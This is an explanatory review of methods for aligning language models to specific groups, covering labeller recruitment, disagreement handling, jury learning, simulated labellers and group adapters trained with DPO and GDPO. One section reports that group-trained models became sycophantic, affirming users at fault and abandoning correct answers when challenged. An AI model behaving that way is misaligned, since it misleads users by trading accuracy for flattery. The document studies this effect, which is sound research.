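If 90% of one group and 20% of another equally large group prefer answer A to answer B, giving each group its own answer satisfies another 30% of all people compared with giving everyone A. If the shares are 80% and 60%, separate answers gain nothing, because most people in both groups prefer A. Those groups are as far apart as groups at 60% and 40%, where separate answers would satisfy another 10%. The distance between groups is therefore not enough to show whether separate answers help. They help only when the two majorities prefer different answers, and the gain is the smaller of the majorities' margins over 50%.

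Group membership can matter little on average across many questions but a lot on a few of them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that predictions made with persona prompts were better on questions where people's answers varied widely than on questions where most people agreed. Without a persona, predictions were better on the questions where most people agreed. Wide variation is only a rough guide to where membership matters, though, since a question can divide every group evenly.

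In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) built this selectivity into a model that detects hate speech. The model first makes a prediction from a comment's text alone. It then adds a correction for the labeller's demographics, with more weight when the first prediction was uncertain. With one version of the model, the chance of ranking an offensive comment above a harmless one rose from 87.1% to 87.4% on one collection of comments and from 71.6% to 75.7% on another.

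Cai and Zafarani also divided one collection into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways. Demographics tended to help more when labellers mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. More training data also helped, and having the same combinations of attributes in the training and test sets helped slightly.

This evidence supports giving groups different answers on questions where their majorities are known to conflict, but not on other questions. To identify those conflicts, a developer has to survey enough members of each group.

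### Groups found by clustering

If demographics predict preferences weakly, a developer can group people by the preferences themselves. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this with written descriptions of people's values. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model predicts ratings from each description. An algorithm then searches 100 candidate descriptions for a small set that gives the lowest total error when each person is assigned to the description that fits them best. New people join the group whose description best predicts a few of their ratings.

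Two clusters predicted new people's ratings of toxicity in chatbot conversations better than grouping people by country, the most predictive demographic attribute in that data. Four clusters predicted political opinions better than grouping people by ideology.

The political clusters nevertheless largely matched ideology, with one almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal. The toxicity clusters had similar demographic makeups and differed mainly in how sensitive their members were to offensive language. Grouping people by census category would not have revealed that difference. However, clustering has an advantage in this comparison because it uses ratings from each new person, while demographic labels are available even for people who have rated nothing.

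Clusters can also reflect how people use a rating scale. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) sorted 348 labellers of English tweets into three clusters based on how often each person called a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were split between yes and no. People in the three clusters called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist, and no single demographic attribute predicted which cluster a person was in. But each set of six labellers had its own batch of about 57 tweets, so some of the difference may come from the tweets.

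A developer who clusters preferences still has to decide how many clusters to use. For the Spanish tweets, a standard measure of cluster separation favoured two. Mohammadi and colleagues used three, because with two, one cluster contained people who had labelled anywhere from 7% to 89% of their tweets as sexist.

People don't know they belong to "Cluster 2" until an algorithm assigns them to it, and rerunning the algorithm with one more cluster may move them. Sorensen and colleagues' descriptions serve somewhat like names for the clusters, but they are a language model's guesses, and people with quite different values can give the same ratings. Such clusters make it hard to meet the requirement in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper that every group should have a way to be represented and to opt out. A disability organisation can ask its members to approve the labelling instructions,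 and members who object can complain or leave. But people with a low tolerance for offensive language have no organisation to speak for them, and nobody in particular is accountable to them for their model's mistakes.

Even so, Sorensen and colleagues argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by demographic traits, many of which, such as birthplace, they don't choose. This argument is strongest when people can read and edit their own descriptions. Otherwise the system is profiling them, and may expose values they would rather keep private. They also think developers should still collect demographic data to check for unfairness. Without it, for example, a developer who trains only by cluster could not find out whether the models serve older people badly.

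An existing group can use clustering and still keep its name and its members' say. For example, the disability organisation could recruit its members as labellers, then cluster their judgements to find out whether they are divided enough to need more than one model.

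## Collecting judgements from a group's own labellers

After choosing a group, a developer needs members' judgements of responses to specific prompts as training data. Even when every labeller belongs to the group, the developer decides how to recruit them, what to show them, what to ask, and what to do when they disagree.

### Recruiting members

A disability organisation can recruit labellers by writing to its own members. Most researchers use a paid online panel, where people have already recorded details such as age and ethnicity. Ali and colleagues recruited their 1,095 American and German labellers through Prolific between September 2024 and January 2025, accepting only people with an approval rating above 95%. They then removed about a quarter of the recruits for failing the attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on every quality. Paying the labellers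 cost about $6,000, or roughly 22 cents for each of the 27,375 ratings.

The remaining sample was lopsided, with 748 White participants and 138 Black ones, 587 liberals and 208 conservatives, and only 46 people over 60. Panels also attract people who have spare time and are comfortable online. A labelling site that requires precise mouse movements would exclude some of the disability organisation's members.

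Some labelling work can hurt the people who do it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, recommend that members of targeted communities help label hate speech, but note that this work repeatedly exposes them to slurs and threats against themselves. They call for proper pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support, and they caution against treating a few recruits as spokespeople for a whole community.

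### How many labellers

Suppose the organisation asks n randomly chosen members whether they prefer response A to response B, and a share p choose A. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 30 members split evenly, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 members. Halving the margin takes four times as many members.

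Zhao and colleagues, who trained group models on Pew surveys, used questions that more than 30 members of a group had answered. If 60% of a group prefers A and 40% prefers B, a random sample of 30 will show a majority for B about 10% of the time and a tie another 8%. When the sample favours B, a developer who trains on the most common answer would train the model on the minority's preference.

General surveys rarely include enough members of a small group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of its members, and getting 385 would take a sample of 3,850. Recruiting directly from the group is much cheaper.

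More ratings from the same people don't make up for having too few people. If thirty members each judge 100 responses, the personal habits of those 30 people affect all 3,000 ratings. The formula also assumes a random sample. If 385 volunteers all come from the most politically active part of the membership, the 5-point margin does not account for that bias.

A developer doesn't need 385 people to judge every prompt. Doing that for the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take nearly 13 million judgements. A model learns patterns across prompts, so the developer can assign only a few labellers to most prompts and have many members judge a small shared set. The shared set measures the group's views, and the other prompts give the model enough variety to learn from.

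A group's ratings can be spread across too many responses. Each of Ali and colleagues' labellers rated five of 1,761 responses, so the 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings, and at least 1,071 responses had no Black rater. A model trained on those ratings has to predict how Black participants would have rated most of the responses.

### Choosing prompts and responses

Ali and colleagues took their prompts from existing test sets for bias and harmful content, keeping those that mentioned gender. A small model without safety training wrote the responses, some with no special instruction and others with instructions to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. All labellers judged responses from the same pool, so the groups' judgements can be compared. But conservative labellers judged a small model's imitation of a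 Republican voter rather than answers written by conservatives.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote their own prompts. Each person held two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. This shows what a group's members want to talk about, which a researcher might not guess. But two people seldom judge the same response, so groups' ratings may differ because they discussed different topics.

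The choice of responses shown to labellers can completely hide a group's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If every reply the model writes is secular, religious labellers can only pick the best-worded one, and they will appear in the data to have no religious preference.

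Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with everyday prompts. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses written to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The team had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time on average.

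The remedy was a one-sentence instruction asking a model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Four training methods that had struggled to learn traditional preferences from ordinary sets did much better with the varied ones. One model with this instruction was more useful than 21 models answering independently.

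For the question about car-free streets, the disability organisation should therefore show its members at least one response that recommends keeping current access. If members could only choose between two polite arguments for closing the streets, the organisation would learn nothing about what they want.

### Instructions and rating scales

The instructions given to labellers partly determine their judgements. Ali and colleagues defined toxicity for their labellers as rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups, a definition they took from earlier research. A shared definition keeps labellers from answering different questions, but the group might have defined toxicity differently. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a response good, so their labellers could apply their own standards, but the ratings are harder to interpret. An organisation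 with its own members could instead let them write the definition.

The developer also chooses which qualities to ask about. Before the PRISM conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale. A single response can also do well on one quality and badly on another. Ali and colleagues' labellers found 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well, which a single overall preference would not show.

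The rating scale matters too. Ali and colleagues used five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and later collapsed the toxicity ratings into three points and into two. They trained models on each version, and toxicity, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data. PRISM participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Sliders capture how strongly someone prefers a response, but two people who like a response equally may give it different scores.

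DPO discards some of this information because it uses only which of two responses has the higher rating. If men rated every response one step less toxic than women did, the order would stay the same and both groups would produce nearly the same preference pairs. A gap between groups' average ratings therefore doesn't guarantee different models, since the groups also have to rank responses differently.

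### When members disagree

Ali and colleagues had about three people rate each response, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating. People from the same group disagreed a lot as well. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.33 means that conservatives disagreed with each other about two thirds as much as they would have if their ratings had been assigned at random.

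A developer has to turn these conflicting ratings into training data. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of doing so, using everyone's toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Requiring unanimity discarded most of the data, which alone could explain the poor result. The gap between averaging and majority vote is more informative, because both leave one rating per response. With three labellers and a five-point scale, all three may well choose different ratings, and the team broke such ties at random. In those cases, majority vote picks one labeller's rating at random, while an average still reflects the disagreement. The result for majority vote was close to that of random selection.

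Keeping every label doesn't always help. Muhumuza and colleagues studied 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. They trained one model on majority labels, one on the proportions of each label, and one with a separate output for every labeller. All three were at least 80% accurate on posts where the labellers agreed and between 54% and 58% accurate where they didn't. The model with separate outputs did worst on the disputed posts, though its wrong predictions also had the lowest confidence.

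Much of that disagreement probably came from labellers noticing the same words but setting different thresholds, rather than from carelessness. Labellers had highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two of them disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by at least half in 58% of cases. The data contain no demographic details, so nobody can tell whether the thresholds differ by demographic group.

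A reasonable default for a group model is to keep every rating and the identity of the labeller who gave it. The developer can still average the ratings later, and can check whether the group contains two camps that need different answers.

### From a group's ratings to a group's model

Ali and colleagues collected ratings and trained models on them, which makes their study the most direct test here of whether a labeller's group matters. They first compared the ratings, and the table shows how the odds of a higher rating differed between groups, after allowing for the other attributes. The last column converts these odds into the share of the other group that would agree that a response has the quality if half of the comparison group agreed.

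| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in odds | Share, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men / women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives / liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives / liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black / White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black / White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
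| Aged 51–60 / aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

The differences are modest, mostly between 5 and 11 points. Black and conservative participants' toxicity ratings were close to those of White and liberal participants, so a general tendency to choose "agree" doesn't seem to explain the differences.

The team then trained separate models with DPO and adapters, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated the training on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

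Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, or about five more responses in every hundred. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. For toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, and none appeared in the quality that the team had not trained for.

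The groups' ratings thus had a small effect on the models. Moving from a two-point to a five-point scale changed toxicity by 0.044, and keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed it by 0.084. Both technical choices had a larger effect than replacing men's ratings with women's.

The statistics also don't show whether another 138 Black participants would have produced the same result. The seven models learned from the same ratings, so agreement among them shows only that the result doesn't depend on the model. A useful control would have been to split one group's labellers at random, train a model on each half, and measure how far the two models differed.

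A lower score does not mean that a model is worse for its group, because GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of emotional awareness to every response. Conservative and Black participants saw emotional awareness in more of the original responses, so they may recognise it in forms that GPT-4o-mini misses. The study did not ask these participants whether their models suit them, which only they could judge.

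### One pool with chosen weights

A compromise between a pooled model and a separate one is to hire labellers from many groups, record who gave each judgement, and decide how much weight to give each group.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built this into a four-step system for judging whether online comments are toxic.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment.
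2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, with a quarter of the seats each for White, Hispanic, Asian and Black jurors.
3. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen labellers who fit the description, and predicts each one's rating.
4. It repeats the draw many times, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

The jury can change with the subject, so that religious labellers fill more seats when a comment is about religion. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows the developer how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

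Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the labellers in a large toxicity dataset. The juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

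Jury learning needs only one set of labels, and a developer can try a new jury without hiring anyone. It also makes explicit whose judgement counts. However, the moderators picked the jurors, and neither the jurors nor the group they came from had a say. The method also works only as well as the model predicts each person's judgements, which is hard for people who have supplied few labels.

Developers can also apply weights during ordinary training, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for text that mainly concerns a minority. In the car-free streets example, the minority supplies 20% of the judgements and the pooled preference for closures is 76%. That preference falls to 50% if each minority judgement counts as much as 5.3 majority judgements.

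Heavy weights make the data less reliable. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 100 labellers, 20 weighted at 5.3 and the rest at 1, this comes to about 54. Weighting gives those 20 people more influence, but the split in their judgements is still uncertain by up to 22 percentage points either way.

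*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a toxicity detection model that accounts for both the labeller's group and the group a comment is about. The model has one component per labeller group and one per target group, and adds their outputs. Ten labeller groups and ten target groups therefore require 20 components. A separate component for every combination would require 100, and many combinations have hardly any data. The developer can give the targeted group's predicted judgement more weight. Gupta and colleagues report better predictions for groups on two datasets. The method requires only each labeller's group, not a personal profile.

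This rule suits an insult aimed at one group, but it helps less with the streets example, where people with limited mobility and young adults without cars both have a stake and someone must decide whose is greater.

### Two public datasets

Developers who can't afford their own labellers can start from existing datasets such as PRISM or Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released. Both record who gave each judgement, which many preference datasets don't.

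| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| Where labellers come from | 75 countries | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Language | English only | Several |
| Source of the responses | 21 models, answering independently | Sets of responses designed to differ in values |
| Overlap between labellers | Little, as people wrote their own prompts | At least ten people on more than 2,500 prompts |
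| Labellers' own words | A statement of values and of how AI should behave, plus feedback on each conversation | Reasons for 44% of choices |

PRISM has richer profiles of its 1,500 participants. They described their own ethnicity and religion, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into categories afterwards, so another team can sort them differently. PRISM includes samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but its participants as a whole lean towards White, Western and educated people. Community Alignment is better for comparing groups, because many people judged the same responses and the responses differed enough for people to disagree about them.

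Neither is large enough for every group. A tenth of PRISM's British sample is 30 people, which brings back the 18-point margin.

Old labels may stay useful for some time. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their original statement of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

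The returning participants also compared models trained on PRISM data, without knowing which model was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a model trained on everyone's pooled judgements 4.3 points above the untuned one, and a model adapted to each individual 5.8 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on varied people's judgements rather than from adapting to each individual. Some of it came from preferences that people share regardless of group. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply, for example, raised by 57% the odds that a participant would choose it. A model trained on one group's labels is likely to pick up such shared preferences along with the group's distinctive views.

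### Using a language model as the labeller

A language model can role-play a member of any group and label thousands of responses in an afternoon. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, each participant's demographics and self-written statements and having it rank the same four chatbots the participant had ranked.

Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real ones, but they were poor at predicting individual preferences. When GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite of the four chatbots 40% of the time. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated labellers might therefore be good enough for finding out which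 chatbot people in general like best, but a group model is meant to reflect the preferences of one group.

For the benchmark in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) the demographic profiles of real respondents to American and international surveys. They then calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explained, both for the real respondents and for the models. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

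The errors would mislead a developer looking for groups that need their own answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between simulated groups was more than twice its real size. The model also misidentified the group with the most extreme view in 50% of comparisons on the American survey and 72% on the international one. On one question about government responsibility, real people with different levels of education were less than 5 points apart, while the simulated ones were 74 points apart. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

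This seems to contradict da Silva and colleagues, who found that models most often make groups too similar. One mechanism could produce both errors. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest that training for accuracy pushes models towards each group's most common answer. Suppose a share p of a group holds a view, and a model attributes it to members with probability q. The chance of being right about a random member is

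pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When a group's labellers are split unevenly between two answers, a model matches a randomly chosen labeller most often by always giving the majority answer. If the split is 60/40, this model matches 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the split matches 52% of the time.

If 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the model gives both groups answer A and the gap disappears. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it can't explain why models sometimes misidentify a group's majority answer.

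Simulated labellers' answers also depend on which attributes the prompt describes. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three Llama models about abortion law, using American personas with up to four attributes. When the personas specified sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the option that always permits abortion. Once the personas included religion, the most common choice was to permit it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, the totals for the finer groups must add up to those for the broad ones, but a developer using simulated labellers can change the group's apparent opinion by adding a line to the prompt.

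A small amount of real data is a better substitute. Chen and colleagues built a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. On the American survey, no model predicted individuals' answers better than the table. On the international survey, the table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%. If a survey has already asked enough members of the group the question, the developer can turn their answers into preference pairs instead of simulating members.

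## Training a separate model for each group

An adapter trained on a group's preference pairs brings a model closer to the group's opinions than a persona prompt does. In the largest comparison so far, the gains were modest, and some groups gained three times as much as others. The usual way of preparing the data teaches the model the group's majority view and discards the minority's views.

### Three uses of the same data

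Suppose the disability organisation shows its members two replies to the question about car-free streets, one that recommends keeping current access and one that recommends more closures. Most members prefer the first, which gives the organisation a preference pair.

With a persona prompt, the organisation only adds a line such as "The user has limited mobility" to every request and does not use the pair.

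Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen reply. If the reply consists of word pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, and x is the prompt, the loss is

SFT loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the chosen reply, and it does not depend on the rejected reply. The model therefore learns the chosen reply's length and tone along with its recommendation, whether or not the members cared about length or tone.

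DPO uses both replies. The loss given earlier depends on how much training raises the log-probability of the chosen reply minus how much it raises that of the rejected one, so features that the two replies share largely cancel. If both are polite and four sentences long, DPO should do little to change the model's politeness or the length of its answers, and should mostly change what it recommends.

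### Thirteen groups and four models

Zhao and colleagues compared all three methods. They divided Pew's respondents into 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. For each group, they applied each method to four open models with three to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and two versions of Qwen2.5. This produced 156 group-aligned models, of which 104 have their own adapter and 52 are a starting model with a persona prompt.

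A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, turned the survey questions into chat requests and wrote replies of two to five sentences for each answer option, under instructions not to hedge or present both sides. A filter removed replies that hedged or refused anyway. The team kept 1,330 questions, using 1,065 for training and 265 for testing.

Each group's model was trained on 30 preference pairs per question. Models for groups being compared used the same questions, so the models for Democrats and Republicans had 28,170 pairs each. The models for men and women had 13,500 each, because men and women differ on fewer questions.

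To test a model, the team calculated how likely it was to produce replies arguing for each option, adjusting for reply length. The model counted as matching a group when its most likely option was the group's most common answer. Across all test questions, the untrained models matched a group 40% of the time on average. The persona prompt raised this to 41%, supervised fine-tuning to 45% and DPO to 47%.

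The persona prompt was a single line describing the user, such as "Education level: HS or less". It did not ask the model to answer on the group's behalf, so a better prompt might have worked better. Earlier studies that used other wordings also found that prompts leave most of the gaps between groups.

### Whether a model learns its own group's views

A model could match its group more often just by learning to choose popular answers. Zhao and colleagues checked for this on questions where two groups' most common answers differ. They counted how often each model chose its own group's answer and how often it chose the other group's.

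| Method | Match with own group | Match with other groups | Significant differences, out of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group alignment | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0 |
| Persona prompt | 0.302 | 0.282 | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.303 | 12 |
| DPO | 0.406 | 0.280 | 16 |

In the first row, the same model answers for every group, so the two rates must be equal. They add up to 0.582, so the untrained models chose an answer favoured by neither group on about 42% of these questions. Both rates could therefore have risen, and would have if training had merely taught the models to pick popular answers. Instead, DPO raised the match with the model's own group by 11.5 percentage points, while the match with other groups fell slightly. This is good evidence that the adapters learned something specific to their groups. The test questions were new to them, so they had not just memorised answers.

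Supervised fine-tuning raised both rates, so part of its gain came from a general improvement at answering survey questions.

How much the models learned depended on the attribute. For politics, DPO produced a gap of 0.268 between a model's matches with its own party and its matches with the other party. For marital status, the gap was 0.072. For middle-income and previously married people, it was about 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. Even after DPO, a group's model failed to choose the group's most common answer on about 59% of the questions where groups differ.

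### Equal budgets and unequal gains

Every group's match improved under DPO, but some improved far more than others. The table averages the four models over all the test questions.

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.405 | 0.534 | 0.129 |
| Republicans | 0.349 | 0.417 | 0.068 |
| Women | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.092 |
| Men | 0.408 | 0.436 | 0.028 |
| Never married | 0.403 | 0.491 | 0.088 |
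| Married or living with a partner | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.049 |

Republicans started with a worse match than Democrats and improved about half as much, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. Women started slightly behind men and ended ahead of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested these differences by resampling the questions 1,000 times. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (95% interval 1.3 to 11.4), and women gained 6.3 points more than men (2.5 to 9.9). Both differences appeared in all four models. The never-married gained 3.6 points more than people with partners, but the interval was 0.1 to 6.7 and the difference was reversed in one of the four models. With 11 comparisons in all, an interval that comes so close to zero is weak evidence of a difference. None of the differences by education or income was statistically significant.

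A group's views may be harder to learn if its members answer less consistently or if those views lie further from the starting model's, so unequal gains don't show that the method treats anyone unfairly. But a city that spends the same amount on every group's model should not expect to serve every group equally well.

### Side effects on unrelated requests

Group alignment trains a model on what one audience likes to hear, so it might also make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in conversations unrelated to the survey questions.

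The researchers asked the models roughly 2,000 factual questions. In some conversations the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one. In others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers also gave the models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. In every case, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Another AI model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how strongly they affirmed the poster, how far they accepted the poster's version of events, and how indirect they were.

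None of these requests named the user's group, and the models with adapters had no persona prompt. Any difference between the answers of the Democrats' model and the Republicans' model therefore had to come from the training, not from a cue about the user. The factual questions contain no such cues. The Reddit posts contain almost no cues about politics, since human checkers could infer the author's leaning from only one of 120 posts, but they could infer gender from 18%.

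After DPO, the Democrats' models affirmed the Reddit authors more than the Republicans' models did (2.93 versus 2.66 on the five-point scale). When challenged, the Democrats' models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one on 10% of questions, and the Republicans' models did so on 13%. The groups differed by more than shuffling the group labels would produce on three of the seven measures: affirming the author, dropping correct answers, and accuracy lost after a challenge. Results on the other four depended mostly on the starting model.

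The shifts often went in opposite directions within one model. For example, the Democrats' models affirmed authors more but accepted their version of events less. Because opposite shifts cancel out, averaging a model's seven shifts with their signs gives only half the movement found by averaging their sizes. Nine of the 52 DPO models had a signed average near zero even though at least one of their measures had moved by more than a standard deviation. A developer who checks a group's model with a single sycophancy score could therefore miss substantial changes.

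Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. In one post, a man had left work for five hours to visit his 92-year-old grandmother in hospital, and his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. The reply from a Democrats' model excused him and blamed the employer, while the reply from the matching Republicans' model defended workplace rules. The most similar training question was whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and most Democrats had answered yes and most Republicans no. The models may have applied their groups' views on work and family to a new case rather than flattered the person who asked.

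DPO caused less disturbance than supervised fine-tuning and matched the groups better. It had the larger gain in 83% of the 52 comparisons.

| Average over all groups and models | Persona prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the user misleads the model | 4.1 points | 7.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Indirectness of replies, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning made replies blunter in all 52 of its models, probably because the training replies all argued for one side without hedging. A model that imitates them learns to be blunt about everything. In DPO's pairs, the chosen and rejected replies were equally blunt, so the bluntness mostly cancelled out. A developer who has to use supervised fine-tuning should check the style of the training replies as carefully as their opinions.

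### What the experiment leaves open

Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random seed. Agreement across four starting models makes the political and gender results more credible, but repeated runs are still needed to measure the variation between seeds.

The study also has no random-group control, and neither do Ali and colleagues' separate models. Any two sets of opinionated replies might push a model's behaviour in different directions, and a control would show how much of the difference in side effects comes from that alone.

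Members of each group only picked from a list of options in Pew's surveys, and a language model wrote all the arguments. No Democrat read the training replies meant to represent Democrats, and no member of any group judged the finished models.

Many people fell outside the categories. The political groups include independents who lean towards a party but not those who don't. The gender groups include only men and women, because the survey offered no other answer. Divorced, separated and widowed people share one category, although an 80-year-old widow and a recently divorced 35-year-old may want different advice. All the respondents were American. The results may not hold for models much larger than eight billion parameters.

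### How minority views disappear

Each preference pair in this experiment favours the group's most common answer, even if barely half the group chose it. If 55% of the organisation's members want to keep current access and 45% want more closures, every pair marks the reply that supports keeping access as better, so the training data are the same as if all the members agreed.

Keeping every member's choice solves the problem for supervised fine-tuning but not for DPO. The table shows what training to completion would produce, starting from a model that gives both answers equally often. It uses β = 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues chose.

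| Members who prefer A | Fine-tuning on every member's choice | DPO on every member's choice | Either method on the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | gives A 55% of the time | 88% | close to 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | close to 100% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | close to 100% |

The DPO column follows from the formula for the best policy. When 55% of the group prefers A to B, the score gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 2.0, so the policy makes A about e² = 7.4 times as likely as B. A small β turns a narrow majority within the group into a strong preference in the model, as it does across a whole population.

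*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tracked how majority and minority preferences fared during DPO training. At the start, a pair that favours A and a pair that favours B push the model equally in opposite directions and cancel out, so only the majority's extra pairs change the model. In the experiments, the majority's preferred replies came to score further above the alternatives, while the minority's preferred replies started with lower scores than the alternatives and fell further behind as training went on.

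### Training towards the whole spread of answers

Yao and colleagues changed the method so that opposing members no longer cancel each other out. In Group Distributional Preference Optimization, or GDPO, the model first states an opinion b and then writes a reply y that argues for it:

π(y | x) = Σ_b π(b | x) × π(y | b, x)

The loss has two parts, one for each step. One part penalises the model when the probabilities it gives to the opinions differ from the shares of the group that hold them. The other is the DPO loss, applied after the opinion has been fixed. When the opinion is "keep current access", the preferred reply is the one that argues for keeping it, and when the opinion is "close more streets", the preferred reply is the one that argues for more closures. The preference pairs no longer conflict, because each applies only to its own opinion.

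Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the average distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the country's, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
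|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

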